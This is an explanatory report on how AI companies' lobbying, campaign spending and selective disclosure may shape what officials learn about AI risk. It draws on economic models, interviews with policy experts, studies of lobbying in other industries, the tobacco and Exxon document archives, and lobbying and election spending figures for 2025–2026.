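Lobbying can inform officials because it is expensive. In 1992 Jan Potters and Frans van Winden, economists at the University of Amsterdam, modelled an interest group that knows something a policymaker does not and has to pay to send her a message. Sometimes the group will pay only if the facts support its position, so she can learn something from its decision to lobby.

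Suppose a developer wants an official to drop a proposed rule. The rule would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales if its model is safe, but only $2 million if the model is dangerous, because it would soon have to withdraw a dangerous model anyway. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, the developer would pay for one only if its model were safe, so the official could infer that the model was safe just from seeing that there was a campaign. If lobbying were free, the developer would lobby either way, and the official would learn nothing from the campaign.

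The argument fails if a dangerous model makes the rule more expensive for its developer, which is at least as plausible. Only a developer with a dangerous model would then gain enough to justify the campaign. An official who understood this would keep the rule, and the money would be wasted. The argument also requires the official to know roughly what the campaign cost and what the company stood to lose. A company that could easily afford $5 million might spend it whatever its tests showed.

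Jacob Coxon's resignation also made his warning somewhat more credible, because someone who did not believe the warning would have been less likely to give up his shares to issue it.

### Free work for allies

In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, of the University of Michigan, tried to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. They argued that lobbyists mostly give these legislators free labour, such as research, draft amendments and advice on which colleagues might support a bill, rather than trying to change anyone's mind. They called this a "legislative subsidy". The legislator keeps her own aims but can do more about those she shares with the lobbyist.

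Suppose a senator cares equally about the dangers of advanced AI and competition with China. A company gives her office background papers and a draft bill on competition with China. Her only technology aide spends a month on them and never gets to the system cards. Nobody has lied to her, and she may know more about competition with China, but she has learned less about the dangers than if the aide had split his month equally between the two subjects.

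Lobbying can change what officials learn without any false statements, because the effect depends on who offers them free help. Campaigners offer it too. ControlAI's briefings, for example, help offices that already have some interest in the risk.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* One, a former congressional staffer, said that companies can support academics who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their views. Another said that some government jobs have no public funding or need money from a third party, and that companies can help fill the gap.

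The former staffer also said that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. This may be because industry-funded staff protect the industry, or because experts recognise unworkable proposals. Wei and colleagues note that companies may fund such posts because badly designed regulation is bad for business, and that more moderate regulation is sometimes desirable. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing industry-funded experts with equally qualified publicly funded ones.

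### Information capture

A company can also influence officials by giving them more than they can read. The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this *information capture*. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), she argued that well-resourced companies gain an advantage through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

American law makes it easier for companies to overload officials with information. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. A company can easily add another hundred pages to its comments, but officials have to read and check them. Any small nonprofit that wants to reply has to do the same, and may give up.

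Suppose a company's submission contains one badly misleading claim, and an official has time to check 20 claims, picked at random. If the submission makes 40 claims, she has a 50% chance of checking the misleading one. If it makes 400, her chance is 5%, even if the other 399 are all true and useful.

Being suspicious of a company that lobbies her does not help an official much, because she still has to decide which of its claims to check. More staff would help, and so would page limits on submissions or a short independent summary. Her own expertise also matters, since a technical appendix that takes her a day to read might take a specialist an hour.

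A long document is weak evidence of information capture. System cards have grown partly because outsiders asked for more disclosure, and frontier AI is complicated whoever explains it. A law that made developers publish every test result would narrow the access gap, but it could widen the understanding gap if nobody had time to read the results. According to Tran and colleagues, public comments on AI rules do not seem to be enough on their own to produce information capture.

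Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include agenda-setting, in which companies influence the questions officials ask, and information management, in which companies withhold information or share it selectively. For example, a company that wanted to avoid a debate about whether to build superintelligence might give officials excellent briefings on how to measure bias in chatbots. The officials would learn more about chatbots, but might not notice that they had never asked whether superintelligence should be built.

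Technical detail can have a similar effect. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing about strategy with the military, which knows more statistics and can produce more of them. An expert at a British think tank said that technical debates can exclude other groups with a stake in a political decision. But governments that want to regulate advanced AI cannot avoid technical questions.

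### Rival advocates

Courts hear biased advocates and rely on each side to expose what the other omits. In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why this can work better than hiring one neutral investigator.

Suppose an official hires one person to look for evidence both for and against releasing an AI model, and can base his pay only on her decision. If he finds strong evidence on both sides, it cancels out and she decides as if he had found nothing. So once he has evidence for one side, he has little reason to look for more, and he may hide any he finds for the other. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, will both keep looking, and each has a reason to reveal what the other has left out.

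This means that a biased lobbyist does less damage to officials' understanding of AI if someone capable opposes her. Campaigners can point out a missing test, and one developer can challenge another's claims. But opponents can expose only what they can find. Transluce could trace OpenAI's agents on the open web, but it could not have found a bad test result that existed only on OpenAI's computers. Developers may also know enough to criticise each other but still agree that none of them should have to publish more.

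Industry lobbyists may also have no well-funded rival. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a few companies with a lot to lose will organise more effectively than a large public whose members each lose a little. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he concludes that legislatures should mostly avoid technology-specific laws and rely on general ones. Wei and colleagues also fear such capture but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments and civil society should build their own technical expertise.

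*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that opt in would receive some protection from lawsuits. The bodies would compete for developers' business, unlike opposing advocates, who compete to persuade an official. A developer might therefore choose the most lenient body, and the proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

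### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. At the time, none of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of possible channels of industry influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

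| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research centres and promote sympathetic academics |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or share it selectively |
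| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and help to host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give to campaigns or offer flattering invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more than they can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of standards committees |

Three to six interviews covered each of five channels: the revolving door between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and public relations. Nobody picked private threats.

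The experts worried much more about what officials pay attention to than about how much they have to read. As an example of agenda-setting, one said companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Another recalled that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when developers normally published more. The only example of overload was the large number of industry comments on a federal framework for managing AI risk.

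The former staffer gave a less sinister example, a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave legislators useful information, mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators could have avoided the bias by refusing to listen to such people, but they would also have lost the expertise.

The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changes what officials believe. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues looked only for influence that harms the public. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some of their answers. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. The interviews took place before the incidents and political fights of 2026.

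### What would count as evidence?

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | A company makes vague claims to officials and becomes more precise once outsiders can check | Companies make precise claims that nobody can check, and these prove accurate even when they hurt the company |
| Withheld evidence | An audit finds that unpublished test results were worse than published ones | The unpublished results are about as good |
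| Costly signal | Companies with the better case spend more, and officials take notice | Spending depends only on how rich a company is |
| Free work for allies | Lobbyists work mainly with friendly offices, which then do more without changing their position | Lobbyists work mainly with opponents, who change their minds |
| Information capture | Officials miss errors in long submissions that they catch in short ones | Rushed officials reach the same conclusions as people with time to check everything |
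| Rival advocates | Officials who hear both sides learn facts that one side left out | Both sides rely on the same company documents, so officials learn nothing new from the second |

Records of meetings would reveal little about whether lobbying informs officials or distorts what they learn. A lobbyist who often visits a friendly senator might be doing her research for free or keeping her from changing her mind. A researcher would learn more by choosing offices at random to receive a company's briefing, then testing both briefed and unbriefed offices on the same facts, including some the company would rather they did not know. Lobbying would be informing the briefed offices if they did better on every kind of fact, but distorting what they learned if they did better only on facts that favoured the company and worse on the rest.

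## What does research on other industries show?

Political scientists have run a roughly similar experiment, but it studied campaign donors rather than company briefings, and measured who got a meeting rather than what anyone learned there. Other researchers have examined lobbyists' fees, tracked whether the richer side wins, and read the internal files of tobacco and oil companies. None of this work is about AI, but some of it covers decades, which no study of AI lobbying can yet do.

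### Do donors get better meetings?

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to one party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. The supporters had all given money to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices this. It sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly chose one from each set to receive an email that called the supporters "local campaign donors". The other two offices received the same request, but with the supporters described as "local constituents".

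| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior figure, including those two | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were far more likely to meet someone important. The top row is based on only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The emails included no claim that anyone had donated to the member being contacted, and someone who has given that member a large sum probably gets at least as much access.

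The offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, rather than as a hint of future donations. Kalla and Broockman point out that a group with few donors could not send either signal.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether donations affect votes, since only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group. It is even weaker evidence about whether donations affect what members know. On AI, the person in the office best able to follow a system card might well be a junior policy aide, and constituents could already meet junior staff. But a member who spends half an hour with donors has less time for researchers, so donations may still affect whose account of a risk she hears in person.

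By contrast, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, used public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access to local government. The two results are compatible because municipalities have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

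### What are lobbyists paid for?

If companies hired lobbyists mainly to explain issues to officials, they should pay most for expertise. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tested this in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

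Lobbying firms report how much each client paid them, which averaged $63,200 per report. The amount was 3 to 5% higher when the team included a specialist in the subject, and 8 to 10% higher when it included someone connected to a politician who worked on that subject. When Bertrand and colleagues compared individual lobbyists with long careers, specialists earned no premium.

Lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they were connected to from one subject to another. If a member of a health committee moved to a defence committee, those lobbyists became more likely to work on defence. A lobbyist whose main asset was knowledge of health policy would have had little reason to move.

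Expertise still mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, roughly 26% of specialists came from the other party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists. A politician who wants to learn something has a reason to cross party lines for an expert, while one interested only in favours has no obvious reason to. However, specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to an average politician.

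When Congress suddenly became more active on a subject, lobbyists who specialized in it did not earn more. Most of the extra work went to non-specialists who started lobbying on it. If the same is true of AI, a rapid rise in the number of AI lobbyists may bring Congress very few people who can explain a test result.

Connected lobbyists may charge high fees because they are scarcer than experts, so the fees do not prove that they mislead anyone. A lobbyist whom a senator trusts can pass on a client's technical evidence accurately. Bertrand and colleagues reject the idea that either connections or expertise alone explains the whole industry.

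*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their expertise more neatly. It looks at lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, their revenue immediately fell by 24%. They had lost their contact but knew as much about policy and procedure as before.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimate that the median lobbyist of this kind lost about $182,000 a year. Revenue had not been declining before the politician left, and it was still about 20% down three years later. The loss was larger when the departing politician was more powerful. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator sat on the Finance Committee and 35% for those whose representative sat on Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law. Lobbyists whose politicians sat on none of the main budget committees had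 no measurable loss.

This is good evidence that clients pay for access. It is only indirect evidence that they get anything for their money, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues did not examine what happened to the legislation the clients lobbied on. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that lobbyists provide free research to legislators who already agree with them, since those legislators should still want the research when it comes from a lobbyist they don't know.

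### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists interviewed lobbyists about their most recent issues and followed 98 of these issues through Washington for about four years. The side with more money, staff and members often lost, and the correlation between resources and success was weak. Policy did not change on most of the issues.

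They gave two main reasons. Rich and poor organisations are often on the same side, so opposing coalitions can be more evenly matched than their individual members. Existing policy also already reflects the advantages wealthy groups had in the past, so its defenders only have to prevent change.

The second reason matters for AI because a developer that likes today's weak disclosure rules only needs them to stay as they are, so Baumgartner's weak correlation is less reassuring than it looks. But his findings also make it harder to blame the industry when a disclosure bill fails, because most attempts to change policy fail, including many with no rich opponent.

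According to Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credit major changes to advocacy groups that claim to speak for the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. The number of lobbyists has grown greatly since the 1960s, but the influence that historians report has not risen to match. However, their books are mostly about laws that passed, so a company that quietly stopped a bill would not appear in them.

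Researchers can follow influence more closely when a federal agency writes a rule, because the agency publishes both the comments it receives and the final text. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

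By contrast, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) found that agencies often cite public comments without changing the binding text of a rule. This was true of about two-thirds of the citations in the 854 federal rules he examined from 2017 to 2023, according to Tran and colleagues' summary. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy.

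The two findings can both be true. About a third of the citations in Love's study still came with a change, and the Yackees measured whose requests the final rules favoured. An agency could reject most comments and still accept more from business than from anyone else. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that in rules of great economic importance, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the comment asked for a change of substance. Agencies replied to legal objections at length but rarely changed the policy in response. A researcher who counts every change equally will therefore overstate how much commenters achieve.

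Comments also miss whatever companies say to officials before an agency publishes a proposal, including anything that persuades it not to publish one.

Congressional attention can also restrain lobbyists or help them, depending on which side members take. Susan Yackee's separate study of 40 rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Judge-Lord reports in *Policy Influence* that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, and that members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

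The evidence that money and connections win access to officials is much stronger than the evidence that they change policy. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi's review of the economic research, still lists the effect of lobbying on policy, and how far it pulls policy away from the public's interests, among the main open problems. Almost none of these studies measured what officials knew before and after they met a lobbyist. The best evidence on that comes from companies whose private files later became public.

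### Tobacco

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research on smoking and lung cancer for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. That December, after experiments in which cigarette tar produced tumours in mice, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York to agree on a response. The next month they placed a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. It denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to cooperate with public health officials.

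Teague's sources were published studies, however, so the companies could not keep the evidence from government scientists. The companies had helped to spread doubt for ten years by January 1964, when the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health official, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

The tobacco companies were more successful with nicotine, because they had done much of the research themselves. Brown & Williamson's British parent company had paid for private studies of how nicotine acts on the body. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The two companies considered giving the studies to the Surgeon General's committee, which was then writing its report, but decided not to. The 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General did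 not formally reverse that judgement until 1988.

This is the clearest known case of an industry withholding relevant research from a government that was asking at the time. But nobody can be sure the studies would have changed the report, because experts then defined addiction more narrowly than they do now and associated it with intoxicating drugs.

In April 1994 seven tobacco chief executives told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, journalists and members of Congress had thousands of pages of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal had copied while working on its files. Another set of documents reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who analysed them with colleagues in *The Cigarette Papers* (1996). Lawsuits by American states then forced tobacco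 companies to hand over millions more pages, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

The tobacco industry's side has continued to bring weaker evidence to regulators. Tran and colleagues cite a study of comments to the Food and Drug Administration, in which opponents of tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or were not peer-reviewed.

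Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009, 45 years after the government's own report on lung cancer and 21 years after its report on addiction. Ignorance cannot fully explain this delay. For most of that time the problem was inaction, and lobbyists directed much of their effort at officials who already knew that cigarettes killed people.

### Exxon's climate projections

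Exxon began serious research on global warming in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected all the known temperature projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with what later happened. Depending on the test, 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C a decade, give or take 0.04°C.

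Supran and his co-authors also gave the projections a skill score. A score of 100% means a perfect match with the observed warming, and zero means no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon's management and its allies told officials something else. The company belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, which in the early 1990s gave lawmakers and journalists a paper that described the role of greenhouse gases as poorly understood. In a 1995 draft, the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. In October 1997, two months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emission limits, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a speech in Beijing that the earth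 was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the administration could have the chairman of the United Nations' climate science panel replaced.

The contrast became widely known in 2015, when Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times published accounts based on old company documents and interviews with former employees. The advisers' draft had become public through a lawsuit a few years earlier. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and says its critics quote selectively. In 2019 it won a case in which New York's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules, but the judge did not rule on what it had told governments about the science.

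Supran and his co-authors' figures show that Exxon's projections agreed with those of academic and government scientists from the same period. Exxon's scientists also published some of their work in journals. The figures do not support the common claim that the company knew something governments did not. Governments could learn that the planet would warm without Exxon's files, but they lacked an admission from the company that its own scientists agreed. That admission would have made the coalition's claims of doubt much harder to believe. Officials' understanding of the science suffered more than their access to it.

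### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI's strongest similarity to the tobacco and oil industries is that companies hold research privately, and the problem is worse in AI. Any doctor could study smokers, and any government could measure temperatures, but nobody outside a developer can experiment on its unreleased model without permission. Brown & Williamson's nicotine studies are therefore a closer parallel than Exxon's projections. OpenAI apparently withheld the German wiki episode in a similar way, but on a far smaller scale, since the episode became public within months and the nicotine studies stayed private for three decades. However, this comparison includes only the AI incidents that have become public.

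A few companies stand to earn a great deal from advanced AI, as in these other industries, while the risks fall on everyone. Tobacco executives could protect themselves by not smoking, but the heads of AI companies could not escape a superintelligence that nobody controls. This gives them a personal reason to want governments to be well informed, unless they think the danger is small or expect a rival to build the system anyway.

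The tobacco companies kept to a shared public position for more than 40 years, until Liggett, the smallest of the major firms, admitted in 1997 that cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer. Oil companies also split, and BP had left the Global Climate Coalition by then. AI developers have disagreed in public from early on, which makes it much harder for the industry to tell officials that the experts see no problem. But Liggett's defection mattered largely because the company handed over documents, including some from meetings with its rivals. When one AI developer criticises another, it usually has no access to the other's test results, so it can offer officials only an opinion.

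Unlike tobacco chief executives in the 1950s, some heads of AI companies warn that their product might kill everyone. Their companies cannot easily switch to denying the risk, but the Frank Statement of 1954 is a reason not to rely on their general promises of openness. Brown & Williamson was among the tobacco companies that promised in that statement to work with public health officials, and nine years later it withheld the nicotine studies.

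The comparison with AI is weakest for harms that have not yet happened. By 1964 doctors had studied thousands of deaths among smokers, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Exxon's early projections were also forecasts, and a manager who read one in 1982 could honestly have doubted it, because it took decades of measurements to establish how accurate they were. Likewise, an AI company that withheld its private estimate of when superintelligence will arrive would be hiding a forecast that might be wrong. Incident logs and test results from existing models record things that have already happened, so for these the nicotine case is a fair warning that companies may withhold what they know.

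The timing of the harm also affects how such records become public. Courts opened the tobacco archives because sick smokers, and states that had paid their medical bills, could sue for losses they had already suffered. If the feared harm from AI is a single catastrophe, lawsuits over it would come too late to help anyone prevent it.

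## How much does the AI industry spend, and who spends against it?

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The reports are a reasonably good record of that spending, but they contain almost nothing about what lobbyists tell officials.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

Meta spends far more on lobbying than either Anthropic or OpenAI. The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's second-quarter figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying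 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the figures for the other three companies come from Infobae (2026). Most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). A dash means none of these reports gives a figure.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 26.29 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | – | – | 17.89 |
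| Google (Alphabet) | 2.9 | 3.57 | – | 13.10 |
| Microsoft | – | 2.69 | – | 9.36 |
| Nvidia | – | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 | nearly 3 |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has risen roughly fortyfold in three years. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put it at $50,000 or more in the third quarter of 2023, the year the company first registered to lobby. Meta spent $5.1 million that quarter, not much less than it spends now. Only part of Meta's budget goes to AI lobbying, since its lobbyists also work on subjects such as privacy and children's safety online.

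Anthropic also had urgent business with the government in 2026 because of its dispute with the Pentagon and the export controls that took its models offline. A company in that position would hire more lobbyists whether or not it wanted officials to know about its test results.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition of lobbying, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which also counts some lobbying of state governments. This makes Nvidia hard to compare with the other two, but it cannot explain why the same three figures would add up to two different totals.

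The watchdog may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. Those firms report what their clients pay them, but a company with its own lobbyists must already include those payments in its total, so adding the two would count some money twice. Nvidia's figures fit this explanation. Infobae gives Nvidia's spending for the first nine months of 2026 as $6.04 million, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), the third quarter was the first in which Nvidia spent more than $2 million. Its own filings for the nine months can therefore add up to at most about $5.4 million (2 + 1.25 + 2.15).

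This is an inference, and confirming it would require checking the outside firms' reports. Until then, $5.79 million is the safer figure. The rise from the previous quarter is large on either count, at 23% according to the watchdog and 31% by the companies' own figures.

Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending from January to June by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations, 10% more than a year earlier. Its list includes Snap, X and TikTok's owners but not Amazon, so this is not a total for the AI industry. It also puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, probably because the company files through several subsidiaries. Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, about three for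 every five members of Congress.

### What a filing leaves out

A quarterly filing lists the total spent, the issues and bills lobbied on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. OpenAI's filing for the third quarter lists Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments, and the Small Business Administration. It doesn't show which senators a lobbyist met or what the lobbyist told them.

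Companies also don't have to say in their lobbying filings whether they supported or opposed a measure, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. A company that wants mandatory safety tests and one that wants to prevent them could both write "AI safety oversight".

Some filings mention safety. In the second quarter, Anthropic listed AI safety standards and Meta listed AI transparency. In the third, OpenAI listed cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Nvidia listed "responsible AI design", a vague term. The items reported from Anthropic's long third-quarter list include export controls, child safety, data centres' electricity costs and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", but not safety tests.

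The Financial Times also found that rules on releasing new models were among the main subjects of AI lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Companies were therefore talking to officials about testing and oversight, but their filings don't show how much they spent on it, because each company reports one sum for all its lobbying in a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.64 million from July to September, so their reported spending on safety or the risk of superintelligence could not have been more than that.

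Estimates of total AI lobbying are also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total could be too high, because it came from searching filings for words including "big data", "autonomous cars" and "smart glasses". A client's whole fee could also count even if its report mentioned AI alongside five other subjects. But the total leaves out companies' in-house lobbying, so it could instead be too low.

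Much of that money also came from outside the AI industry, and some came from the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' association paid outside lobbying firms more than Anthropic did. Both associations were defending copyright. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now," which may explain why the advocacy group Public Citizen found more than one in four federal lobbyists working on AI (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*).

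*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports a later Bloomberg Government count of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million listed as a record for late 2025 in the earlier count. The method probably changed between the two counts, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

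Some efforts to influence officials do not appear in lobbying filings. The defence company TurbineOne pays the firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to present its AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne and does not have to disclose the fees. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so his company does not have to name him. Altman's conversation with the White House about slowing AI development may not be identifiable in any filing.

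### Europe and the American states

The European Union's Transparency Register asks organisations to estimate, within a range, what they spend each year on lobbying EU institutions. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the technology industry's entries and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta alone declared about €10 million. As in Washington, these sums are not divided by subject and cover everything the companies lobby about, including competition law and advertising.

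The UK does not publish comparable figures. Its lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for clients, not companies' own staff, and it lists the clients but not the fees. Government departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. The British public can therefore find out that a minister met OpenAI, but not what OpenAI spent on lobbying. US lobbying filings usually don't show which senators a company met.

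The federal totals would miss much of the lobbying in American states, which have their own rules. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The state was considering an AI safety law at the time.

### Campaign money

Election spending is separate from lobbying. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs advertise to voters and do not have to explain anything to officials, so they affect what Congress knows about AI indirectly, by influencing who wins and what members are afraid to say.

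Two political networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms, each with one super PAC supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First, founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic.

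The network that wants stricter rules spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg story written after the election, reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. CNBC counted only spending for or against federal candidates up to 20 October. It found about $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards and $34 million from Leading the Future, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The counts differ partly because CNBC stopped two weeks before election day and left out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida.

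A large part of this money went into one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. A Public First committee spent about $15 million to support him, and a Leading the Future committee spent about $8 million to oppose him. He lost by four points.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PACs.

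The restriction matters less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from ordinary donors and needs $5 million for research and $10 million for elections. If a company gives it $5 million for research only, the nonprofit can spend the full $10 million from its other donors on elections. Without the gift, funding the research would have left only $5 million for elections, so the gift allows more election advertising even though it doesn't pay for any directly.

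Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the campaign but did not spend it all. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million. The group's founders made larger donations elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts $116 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from the Brockmans. Much of this went to causes other than AI. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, spent more than $445 million, far more than both AI networks combined.

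Meta has concentrated on the states. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times report that the company set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, about two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The $65 million is a budget, so Meta may have spent more or less.

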